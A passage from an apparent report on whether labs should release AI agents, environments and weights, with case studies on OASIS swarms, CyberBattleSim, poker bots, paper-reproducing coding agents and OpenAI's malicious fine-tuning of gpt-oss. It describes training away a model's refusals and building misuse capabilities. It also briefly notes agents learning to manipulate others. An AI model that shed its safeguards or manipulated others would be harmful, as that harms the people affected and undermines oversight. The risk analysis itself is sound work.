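*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source simulator of X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. Each agent is a language model with a user profile and a memory. A recommendation system picks the posts it sees, and the agent chooses actions such as posting, following, disliking or doing nothing.

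Parts of the environment follow the real platforms closely. For Reddit, OASIS ranks posts by a formula that the platform had disclosed:

$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,\,1)\big) + \operatorname{sign}(u-d)\cdot\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

where $u$ and $d$ are votes for and against, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed date. For posts with more votes for than against, being 12.5 hours newer counts as much as having ten times the margin of votes.

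The agents don't fully match real users. When Yang and colleagues replayed 198 real cases of a post spreading on X, the simulated spread was off by about 30% on their error measure, and the chains of reposts were too short. On Reddit, when a comment started out with one dislike, the agents tended to add more, whereas people were more likely to correct the score upwards. The team also released four true news stories and four false versions among a million agents, which took up to a week on 24 high-end Nvidia A100 chips. The false stories led to more related posts, but the team counted a post as related if its wording resembled the story's, so a post debunking a false story could count too.

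*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that OASIS reaches this size by not calling the language model for every action and by keeping only some agents active at any time. Builders have to trade the number of agents against the accuracy of each.

As published, OASIS has no reward and doesn't train its agents. The danger comes from what others might add to it. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) extended OASIS to simulate coordinated malicious groups and published their code.

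In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe the danger such work is meant to prepare for. A malicious swarm is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. It could make a fringe opinion look like common sense by having thousands of apparently independent people repeat it. The team presents these harms as conditional. Their main historical example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, is weak because 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI will remove some of the limits of an operation run by people.

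They argue that simulation may be the only reliable way for defenders to learn how swarms behave, because defenders can't see how a hostile swarm makes its decisions. A simulator also lets attackers rehearse in private. But attackers can experiment on real users, as Schroeder and colleagues expect them to, while researchers can't ethically run a manipulation campaign on the public to test a detector. A simulator on its own therefore probably helps defenders more. Releasing agents trained in it to spread messages would be much harder to justify, since defenders would need to study them, while attackers could use them.

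### Network attack and defence

Microsoft published CyberBattleSim, an open-source environment for network security research, in 2021. It represents a company's network as a graph whose nodes are machines. An attacking agent starts with a limited view of the network and earns reward by taking over parts of it. The environment simulates attacks without sending real network traffic or running real software.

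When Microsoft released the simulator, it argued that this abstraction is itself a safeguard, because nobody can apply agents from such a simple world directly to real systems. The argument holds for direct use, since a real network doesn't supply observations or accept actions in the format these agents expect. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) makes the same point about abstract simulators in general, saying that their agents offer high-level insight but can't work directly on a real network.

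Abstraction also makes the environment easier to use, since researchers don't need to build their own network, as *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) points out. But it also makes the trained agents less useful to defenders. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey, names the persistent gap between simulated and real networks as a key obstacle to using agents trained in CyberBattleSim, and that obstacle applies to a company protecting its systems as well as to a criminal attacking them.

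Others can also narrow the gap between simulation and real networks. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* describes an environment that pairs a fast simulator with an emulated network, which more closely copies a real one, and reports that agents can move directly from the simulator to the emulated network. CyberBattleSim's code is open, so Microsoft's safeguard of leaving out detail works only as long as nobody adds that detail. The safeguard also doesn't cover language-model agents that train on running software, because their training environment already resembles the systems where they would be used.

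### Attackers and defenders trained together

CyberBattleSim focuses more on attack than defence. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) notes that its defences are fixed features of the network, with no defender that adapts. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) adds a defender that learns alongside the attacker. This should produce better defenders, since a defender trained against only one kind of attack may fail against another.

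It also means a lab can't train a strong defender in this way without producing a strong attacker. If the lab publishes the defender and withholds the attacker, anyone with the environment and the defender's parameters can still train a new attacker against it, sometimes with a small fraction of the compute used to train the defender, as happened with KataGo. Publishing only the environment makes it harder to train an attacker, but others then have to train their own defenders from scratch.

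Self-play also makes an environment harder to judge in advance. As each side improves, the other's task keeps getting more difficult, even though nobody writes new tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that this can produce abilities nobody intended, and cites an experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

A lab's own training runs therefore show only what the agents had learned by the time it stopped. If OpenAI had ended its hide-and-seek run early, it would never have seen agents riding boxes. An outsider with more computing power could keep training past the point where a lab judged its environment harmless. But the environment's rules limit what agents can learn. However long an agent practices in CyberBattleSim, it can't learn details of real networks that the simulation leaves out.

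### Drone teams

Roboticists build simulators so that policies trained in them will fly real machines, which is the opposite of what Microsoft's safeguard is meant to do. In *Learning to Fly*, Panerati and colleagues (2021) released gym-pybullet-drones, an open-source environment in which several small quadcopters can learn to fly together. It models the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, and includes drag and the air pushed down by drones overhead. A Crazyflie is too small to do much damage, but keeping formation and avoiding collisions are useful to larger drones too.

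Drone attacks are also harder to defend against than software attacks, and publishing better drone control doesn't improve an airport's physical defences. Shevlane and Dafoe used drones as an example of a technology without a cheap, effective countermeasure, because an attacker can choose among many targets on a site and many routes to each.

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) collects cases of open robotics software reaching armed groups. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, an open-source flight control program, in attack drones, and the Islamic State used open-source software with commercial drones. These examples involve finished software that is easy to reuse. None involves a trained policy for a team of drones, so they do not yet show that releasing such a policy would add to the harm.

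Righetti and Boulanin propose that the field sort its work into risk levels rather than close research indiscriminately. Low-risk work would need no checks. Reviewers would screen high-risk papers before they appeared on preprint servers, at conferences or in journals, and people who wanted the code or data would have to prove their identity through a trusted source and say how they meant to use it. Work in an unacceptable category could not appear in mainstream venues. They point out that the biology preprint server bioRxiv already screens submissions, and that companies that make synthetic genes check their customers.

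Righetti and Boulanin anticipate some of the objections roboticists could raise to this. Labs, companies or governments might use the rules as an excuse to keep research closed. People also disagree about which uses are wrong. In their version for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, they accept that open drone technology arguably empowered Ukrainians to defend their country. A reviewer who blocked Betaflight as too dangerous would have denied it to Ukraine and hobbyists as well as terrorists.

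The comparison with gene synthesis is weaker than it looks because a gene company ships a physical product and can refuse an order, whereas one approved user can pass copies of the code to anyone. A statement of intended use also helps only if the applicant is honest, and the identity check could shut out amateurs and students who have no recognised institution to vouch for them.

Sorting work into risk levels is difficult too. Righetti and Boulanin concede that the misuse of basic research is hard to foresee. Their sample risk matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 3. An unlikely but very severe misuse scores 3, which the grid marks as medium risk but the key below it marks as low. They offer the matrix only as an example, but reviewers would face such cases often, and under the scheme the risk level decides whether a project needs any checks.

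They also suggest that a professional body keep a record of real cases of people misusing robotics research, noting which technology was involved and where. Roboticists would have little reason to object, and without such a record, any line between medium and high risk would be largely guesswork.

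## How much a release adds to what others can already do

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. A poker program that could help cheats may still be fairly safe to publish if they already have something just as good. To estimate marginal risk, a lab has to compare what happens with and without the release. Without it, outsiders can still rebuild the work from the paper, buy a rival product or make do with an older program.

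### A simple model

Suppose a lab has published a paper and is deciding whether to add the code. Some groups would misuse the system, and each of them would manage to rebuild it sooner or later. The release then changes only when they get it. The added harm is

$$R = g \times f \times d \times (m_0 - m_1)$$

where $g$ is the number of groups, $f$ the number of incidents each group causes per month, and $d$ the harm per incident. A group needs $m_0$ months to get the system working without the release and $m_1$ months with it, so $m_0 - m_1$ is the time by which the release brings the capability forward.

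All the numbers in this example are invented. Once active, twenty groups each cause 0.1 incidents a month, and each incident costs its victims $50,000, so together the groups do $100,000 of harm a month. Rebuilding the system from the paper takes eight months, and getting the released code to run takes one, so releasing the code adds seven months of harm, or $700,000. If AI coding agents cut the rebuilding time to two months, the release adds only $100,000.

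| Harm in the first year | Code released | Code withheld | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding takes 8 months | $1,100,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Rebuilding takes 2 months | $1,100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Marginal risk is lower in the second row only because withholding the code no longer prevents the harm. Victims are worse off than in the first row if the lab withholds the code, and no better off if the lab releases it. A lab that says "they could rebuild it from the paper anyway" may be right about the code, but then most of the added harm comes from the paper, and the lab should have asked how much the paper would add to what others could already do before publishing it.

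The model omits some factors that can matter more than those it includes. For example, it assumes that every group would eventually rebuild the system. Suppose that five more groups could run released code but could never write their own. Together they would do $25,000 of harm a month for as long as the system stayed useful. If it stayed useful for three years, they would be active for 35 months and do $875,000 of harm, more than the release added through the other twenty groups. Many of the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who can apply research but couldn't have produced it, are in this position.

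The benefit to defenders needs to be subtracted from the added harm. If the release also helped defenders prevent a tenth of the incidents, it would save $10,000 a month, or $120,000 over a year. That would outweigh the added harm if rebuilding takes two months, but not if it takes eight.

Averages also hide rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-dollar loss adds $1 million to the expected harm, but a record of past incidents would probably not show it. This hardly matters for a poker program, but it could determine whether a lab should release an agent that breaks into networks.

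Finally, the groups in the model don't affect one another, but in practice the first group to rebuild a system may publish its version, so everyone else can use it without waiting any longer.

A lab will rarely know $g$, $f$ or $d$ to within a factor of ten. It can learn more about $m_0$ and $m_1$, because people have rebuilt published systems and the dates are on record.

### Pluribus

In July 2019 Noam Brown of Facebook (now Meta) and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University announced Pluribus, the first program to beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In this form of poker, each player has two hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips.

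Pluribus learned through self-play, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, the training algorithm reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It kept a running total of these differences, known as regrets, and chose actions with higher regret more often. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which Pluribus improved during real hands by searching a few moves ahead.

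Training Pluribus took eight days on one 64-core server without graphics chips, and Facebook (2019) put the cost of renting the computing at less than $150. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives 12,400 core hours, compared with about 15 million for Libratus, the two-player program Brown and Sandholm had built two years earlier. Pluribus needed two ordinary processors during play, while AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse.

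Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, over 12 days. Facebook calculated that if each chip had been worth a dollar, the program would have won about $1,000 an hour. Facebook meant this as a measure of skill, but it also gives an idea of what someone using the program to cheat might earn at a high-stakes table.

The team decided against releasing the code because people play poker for money, and it judged that the risk outweighed the benefits. It published pseudocode for the main components with the paper so that other researchers could follow the method. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* described the pseudocode as a detailed explanation of each necessary step.

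Brown said that the team had withheld the code "in part because of the potential impact on the poker community". Two companies founded by Sandholm also held exclusive licences to the technology from his laboratory, and large parts of Pluribus consisted of that technology and code. One of the companies, Strategic Machine, was applying the technology to poker, among other things. The licences would have made a full public release difficult whatever the team thought about cheating, so Pluribus is weak evidence of how researchers decide when risk is the only consideration.

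The cost of computing power did almost nothing to protect poker players from Pluribus, since anyone with $150 could afford the training run. The remaining barrier was the time and skill needed to turn the published pseudocode into a working program. Withholding the code kept Pluribus from people who could run a program but not write one, though it did much less to stop good programmers.

### ReBeL

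The next year Brown, Bakhtin and two colleagues at Facebook described a more general program, ReBeL, in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). They wanted to use the approach that had worked in Go and chess, where a program searches ahead during both training and play. That approach fails in poker because the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, for example, opponents soon learn to fold.

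ReBeL gets around this by treating poker as a different game with the same strategy. In a simple example, two players each get one card from a 52-card deck, and only a referee can see the cards. Each player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee acts for them accordingly. Everybody can then work out the probability that each player holds each card. The game no longer has any private information, and 104 probabilities and the public history of the hand describe its state. ReBeL trains on such states through self-play.

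ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player poker, by 165 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand over 7,500 hands. The margin of error was wide, with a standard deviation of 69 thousandths. ReBeL took less than two seconds a hand on average.

Brown and colleagues named cheating at poker as the most immediate risk of their work on ReBeL. They acknowledged that superhuman poker programs already existed, but noted that these generally assumed players had a certain number of chips or used certain bet sizes. At a real table, chip counts change after every hand and people bet odd amounts, and the older programs took too long to recompute a strategy for each new case during play. ReBeL could do it in seconds, which was part of the reason the team gave for withholding the poker code.

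For Meta's *ReBeL* (2020), Brown and colleagues released their implementation for Liar's Dice instead of the one for poker. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice that only they can see, bid on how many dice in total show a certain face, and challenge bids they don't believe. Fewer people play it competitively than poker. The researchers also thought it suited research better, since the code is easier to understand and the size of the game is easy to adjust. They presented the release as a way for others to build on the results.

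This was a clever choice that let anyone, including critics, check that the algorithm approaches an optimal strategy in Liar's Dice. They couldn't check the poker results, including the win over Kim, in the same way.

Releasing the Liar's Dice code also gave poker cheats some help, because ReBeL is a general algorithm and the code contains much of what a programmer would need for poker. They would still need to add the rules of poker, the simplified betting options and the right settings, some of which the paper describes. Hardware was the larger obstacle. Facebook used one machine to train ReBeL's networks and up to 128 machines, each with eight graphics chips, to generate games. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, those 1,024 chips would cost about $49,000 a day. For ReBeL, unlike Pluribus, releasing the trained parameters would therefore have saved a small group far more than releasing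 the code.

Even then, cheaters would have gained an advantage mostly at two-player tables. ReBeL's theoretical guarantees cover only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Did withholding the poker code protect anyone?

Public evidence can't show whether Facebook's decision not to publish its code reduced the number of bots in online poker after 2019. Poker sites can count only the bots they catch, so if a site bans more accounts one year, it may have more bots or better detection. There is also no comparable online poker market in which the code was published.

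There are reasons to think the effect was small. By 2020, software assistance was already common enough in online poker that a serious match against a professional needed careful monitoring. Most cheats need only a program that beats casual players at low stakes, and such programs had existed for years. The published pseudocode gave a capable programmer most of what they needed to write a stronger one.

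Turning pseudocode into a fast, reliable program still takes weeks or months of skilled work, and some cheats would not have bothered. A finished program would also have reached people who couldn't write one. These two groups can account for most of the misuse a release adds. Withholding the program may therefore have delayed some misuse and prevented a little, though nobody can say how much, and it didn't prevent cheating with poker software in general.

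The decision not to release Pluribus held back research less than it might have, because the pseudocode let other researchers learn the method. The main loss was that outsiders couldn't train opponents against Pluribus to look for weaknesses, as others later did with KataGo.

### AlphaGo Zero and its successors

DeepMind made a similar choice with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by self-play. In October 2017 it published a detailed explanation of the method in *Nature*, without the code or parameters. The hard part for others to copy was the computing.

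Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, began an open reimplementation called Leela Zero within weeks of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper. A skilled individual could write the program, but the project estimated that repeating DeepMind's training run on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years. Pascutto therefore divided the work among volunteers, who generated games on their home computers.

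Facebook had the hardware to train a strong Go program alone, and in May 2018 it released ELF OpenGo with code and parameters. In February 2019, David Wu reported that his Go program KataGo had overtaken the final version of ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs.

| Program | First public | Computing used | Cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Late 2017 | Volunteers' home computers, over many months | Spread among the volunteers |
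| ELF OpenGo | May 2018 | About 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks | About $1.3 million |
| KataGo (first long run) | February 2019 | Fewer than 30 graphics chips for 19 days | Less than $28,000 |

The costs are rough because they are based on a single chip rental price for different years and leave out salaries and failed runs. The fifty-fold drop between the second and third rows came mostly from better training methods.

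DeepMind's decision not to publish its parameters therefore kept the public from having strong Go programs for a little over six months. Once Facebook published its own parameters, DeepMind's choice made little difference. Contributors to Leela Zero converted Facebook's parameters for use in their program. In the model, $m_0$ would have been very different for a volunteer project and for a company with 2,000 graphics chips, but it was the same for everybody once the company published.

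The same could happen with a more dangerous agent. Withholding parameters delays access only until the first competent group chooses to release a copy, which the original lab can't control. The delay can still be useful, since six months may be long enough to warn people or fix a vulnerability if somebody uses the time. In Go there was little to prepare for, because the main misuse was cheating in online games, and the later open programs gave players strong training partners and researchers something to study.

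The two games also differ in how much AI coding agents would help someone copy the system. The main obstacle to copying Pluribus was programming, which is now much cheaper. For AlphaGo Zero the main obstacle was the training run, and although a coding agent can write the training program, whoever runs it still has to pay for the chips.

### Agents that rebuild work from papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference from scratch, including the code and the experiments. The team worked with the papers' original authors to divide the replications into 8,316 small, separately graded tasks. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. People with doctorate-level training in the field did better on a subset. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports scores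 on matched papers of 27% for the best agent at the time and 41% for humans.

Those models are long out of date. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) covers 93 reproduction tasks from several sciences. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score at 59.08%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.17%. The tasks come from a different set of papers, so the rise from 21% reflects both progress and differences between the tests. Still, a rise that large would be hard to explain without a large improvement in the agents.

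Full reproduction is still rare. GPT-6 Astra reached the 90% score that counts as full reproduction on 13 of the 93 tasks. Across models, the average partial score was 49.26% and the average rate of full reproduction was 8.60%. Average scores ranged from 34% for research on radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so an overall average is a poor guide to any one paper.

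In other tests, agents also got most of the way without finishing. *PRBench* (March 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 30 physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and none reproduced a whole paper. The agents understood the methods moderately well but kept getting the numbers wrong.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran an open challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, claim by claim with coding agents. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 12% (266). Missing materials were one of the main reasons for inconclusive results, although participants chose their own papers and many ran only small-scale tests.

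Training can make agents better at replicating research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Faraday to direct a stronger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. For each task, the agent had an hour and one-seventh of a high-end graphics chip to recreate a blacked-out figure from a paper. If the full experiment was too large, the agent had to design a smaller one that tested the same idea. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences, which were new to it.

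Faraday's average gain was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. The judge could also have favoured Faraday, because it was a version of Codex running GPT-5.5, the same system Faraday used as a tool. Human experts did agree that Faraday was better on a sample of attempts where the judge had put it ahead. Faraday has only 27 billion parameters, which matters for a release decision because it shows that a fairly small model can learn to get more out of a coding agent that anyone can rent.

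### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A lab may also let people use a program without showing them its source code. MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, measures how well agents can rebuild programs without seeing the code. An agent can run the original any number of times, and its own version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests, including some that the agent hasn't seen. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and cryptography and compression tools.

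The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to finish a task that METR and Epoch AI estimated would take a person two to 17 weeks. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the test and could handle only simpler programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run in the headline cost $2,600.

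In the invented example, coding agents cut rebuilding time from eight months to two. Going from at least two weeks to 14 hours is proportionally a much bigger cut, though it comes from a single successful task. A group also needs time to deploy a system and find victims, and coding agents may not shorten that as much.

MirrorCode is in one way a better guide than papers to rebuilding game-playing programs, because the agent can test its work in both MirrorCode and games. In MirrorCode, it can compare its program's output with the original's at any time. If it is rebuilding a poker program, it can play matches against older programs or earlier versions of its own, so it doesn't need access to Pluribus to find out whether its program wins.

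Salunkhe and colleagues found that the lack of such checks is a large part of why agents fail to reproduce papers. The most common error in their 400 attempts was to code the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. This happened 63 times, 38 of them on papers without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually tested it against a published figure before using computing time on it. This suggests that game agents should be easier to rebuild than most published work if training them takes little compute, though no experiment has tested this directly on a program like Pluribus.

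### Environments that models write themselves

Coding agents can also write training environments. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) describes a pipeline that produces machine-learning research tasks without human supervision. GPT-5 proposes a topic, then writes a task description and names a suitable dataset, and the pipeline searches Hugging Face for a match. GPT-5 then writes starter code for a simple solution and a script that scores attempts to improve on it.

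Many of these tasks don't work at first, so GPT-5 tries each one. If the program crashes or returns a meaningless score, the model repairs the code using the error messages or starts again. The pipeline discards tasks that still fail after several rounds. Of 1,000 topics, 914 reached this test and 555 passed it. Cai and colleagues used records of GPT-5 working on the tasks to train three small open models, whose average scores on a separate set of research tasks rose by between 5.7% and 9.1%.

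Passing the test shows that an environment runs, but not that the score rewards the right thing. On 195 of the 555 tasks, GPT-5 never improved on the starter solution in up to 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that the set includes hard tasks. But some of the 195 may be faulty, and a check only for crashes wouldn't distinguish faulty tasks from hard ones. Falck and colleagues also generated their 310 tasks automatically, from 100 papers, but then inspected each task by hand and removed the bad ones.

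The pipeline's topics included multi-agent matrix games, which are tables that give each player's payoff for every combination of moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. A lab would gain almost nothing by keeping an environment like that secret. Hide-and-seek is much harder to reproduce, because a generated copy of the game might run perfectly and still never produce agents that lock away the ramps.

Market prices are a rough guide to which environments are still hard to generate. AI companies have the best coding agents, and would have little reason to pay the prices that Barber and Denain reported if an agent could produce the same environments for a few dollars. Part of the price is for exclusivity, but much of it must be for realism and for graders that models can't easily cheat. Withholding an environment therefore protects most when building it took a lot of expert judgement, which is also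 when outsiders would gain most from a release.

### Is a detailed paper as good as its code?

The best evidence so far suggests that agents can't turn every detailed paper into working code. If they could, a lab would protect nothing by publishing a paper without its code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent behind the 41% success rate in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, had a success rate of only 12% on papers without code. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the agent could have been helped by memorised code on papers whose code had been released.

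The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and the strongest agents would probably do better on both groups. The results from October 2026 suggest that they would still fall well short of full reproduction on most papers. One reason, according to Falck and colleagues, is that a paper leaves out details that its authors forgot, thought obvious or never noticed. Better programming alone won't recover these details, because somebody has to find them again by experiment.

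However, someone who wants to cheat at poker doesn't need to reproduce a published result in full. A program that wins half as much as Pluribus would fail a test that requires matching the published result, but it would still make money. Partial scores may therefore be more relevant than full reproductions for estimating misuse, and they are much higher.

An attacker can also try more than once. The average attempt in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues cost $12.21. If each attempt on a paper without code had an independent 12% chance of success, 18 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, for around $220. The real chance is lower, because an agent that fails on a hard paper is likely to fail on it again for the same reason. The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt. Agents in the study claimed 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed 73. Success is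 easier to recognise with a game-playing program, because the attacker can test it by playing it.

Some commercial agents may refuse to help. Claude Fable 5.1 declined about 12% of the tasks in *PAPERBENCHX*, and the team counted another Claude model's work instead. Refusals could slow down an attacker who depends on one company's agent, but they don't prevent the use of open models, which anyone can run and modify. Open models are behind the best closed ones but improving.

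Coding agents have therefore reduced the protection that comes from withholding code, especially for programs like Pluribus that are cheap to train and easy to test. That protection has fallen less for agents that need long training runs. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, coding agents reproduced only one result in 48 attempts on the papers with the largest computing budgets. They used just 6.2% of the computing time they had, so the budgets didn't stop them, and large projects also seem to be harder to manage. If a lab's agents took thousands of chips to train, their parameters remain worth protecting even after the method is published.

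A lab can estimate where its own project falls by testing it. Before releasing the code, it can give the paper alone to a good coding agent, or to an engineer who didn't work on the project, and record how long a working copy takes and what it costs. Repeating the test with the code included gives an estimate of $m_1$. Most single attempts cost far less than the original research, so the lab can afford several, with the strongest agent available and with an open one. It should run the tests again shortly before the release date, because outsiders will have better agents than those used a year earlier.

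## Testing agent parameters before publishing them

Before publishing parameters that outsiders couldn't easily train themselves, a lab needs to test both how the agents behave at the end of training and what they could do if other people modified them.

While a lab runs an agent on its own machines, it can monitor its use, ban users and withdraw the agent if something goes wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a lab permanently loses these options once it publishes the parameters. People can copy the parameters and run the agent on private systems that nobody monitors.

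Safeguards trained into the parameters don't last either. A language model refuses dangerous requests because training made refusal likely, and anyone who has the parameters can retrain it with the opposite reward. They can also teach it new skills in their own environment.

### Parameters and a matching environment

Releasing parameters and an environment together can add more risk than releasing either alone. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a criminal group has $100,000. Building a realistic copy of a company's network would cost it $150,000, training an agent from scratch $2 million, and improving an existing agent $60,000. If a lab publishes only the agent, the group still needs $210,000 to build the network and do the extra training. If the lab publishes only the environment, the group needs $2 million to train an agent. If the lab publishes both, the group needs $60,000,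 which is within its budget.

People can combine an environment from one lab with agent parameters from another. Language-model agents read and write text, so most of them can work in most environments built for such agents. A lab that publishes only a network-attack environment should therefore test what the best existing open models can learn in it. A lab that publishes only parameters should likewise try training them in the most relevant public environments.

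### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. Before the release, the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, a process that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of tasks. Earlier developers had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but those refusal rates describe only the version they released.

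The team imagined an attacker who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which was probably better than anything most attackers had.

It began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained for two kinds of harm:

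- **Biology.** The model answered biology questions in an environment with a web browser. The training data included material that a novice would probably have struggled to assemble.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model worked in a terminal on 264 hacking exercises of the kind used in competitions, also with a browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

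OpenAI's internal rules also covered AI systems that improve themselves, but the team left that out because it judged gpt-oss to be far from the danger level.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology only, the team also compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

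On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the team's approximate baseline for human experts, which a test of the released version alone would not have shown.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

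Cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. On 74% of attempts, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

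These results supported the release. The fine-tuned model was mostly no better than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High", so its absolute risk seemed acceptable. It was also only slightly ahead of other open models in biology, so its marginal risk seemed small. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it might slightly increase what people could do in biology. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision, along with threat models and safeguards. OpenAI kept the fine-tuned parameters private and published only an outline of the training.

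### Weak points in the test

OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison with other open models wasn't like for like. This probably makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to the others than it was, because they would also have become more capable with the same fine-tuning. If so, the conclusion about marginal risk in biology is cautious. In cybersecurity, the team had no open model to compare with, so that half of the study provides little evidence about what the release added beyond the models people could already download.

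Using o3 as a ceiling is more questionable. A score below o3's is reassuring only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly. In addition, gpt-oss and o3 scored almost the same on SecureBio's biology tests. People also used o3 through OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor them. A copy of gpt-oss with the same abilities is riskier than o3 because nobody can cut off its users.

Comparing each release with the one before can also hide a steady rise in risk. If ten labs in turn publish a model that scores three points higher than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, but the tenth model will score 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that labs consider absolute risk too.

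The test also measured only what OpenAI could do with the model in 2025, but an attacker can keep the file and wait for better training methods. Those methods might fix failures such as bad time management and clumsy use of tools. The team gave the model simple tools and didn't try having it delegate work to other agents, although the team cites research in which delegation improved performance. The team also had no examples of previously unknown software flaws to train on, and didn't try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

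A lab can allow for later progress by requiring its fine-tuned model to stay below the danger level by some margin. If the model comes close to that level with today's methods, the lab should assume that somebody will eventually push it over. It is hard to say how large the margin should be, because nobody has published a repeat of the gpt-oss test using methods from a year later to show how much an old model gains. OpenAI could run one cheaply, and other labs would learn a lot from it.

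### Kimi K2.5, a model trained to direct a team

In early 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model that had learned to manage other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, calls this arrangement Agent Swarm. One agent, the orchestrator, divides a task into parts, creates subagents to work on the parts simultaneously, and combines their results.

Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are earlier copies of the model with fixed parameters, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations. In stochastic-game terms, the subagents become part of the transition rule $T$, which stays fixed during training, unlike in hide-and-seek. Moonshot also didn't have to work out which agent contributed to a correct answer.

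The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

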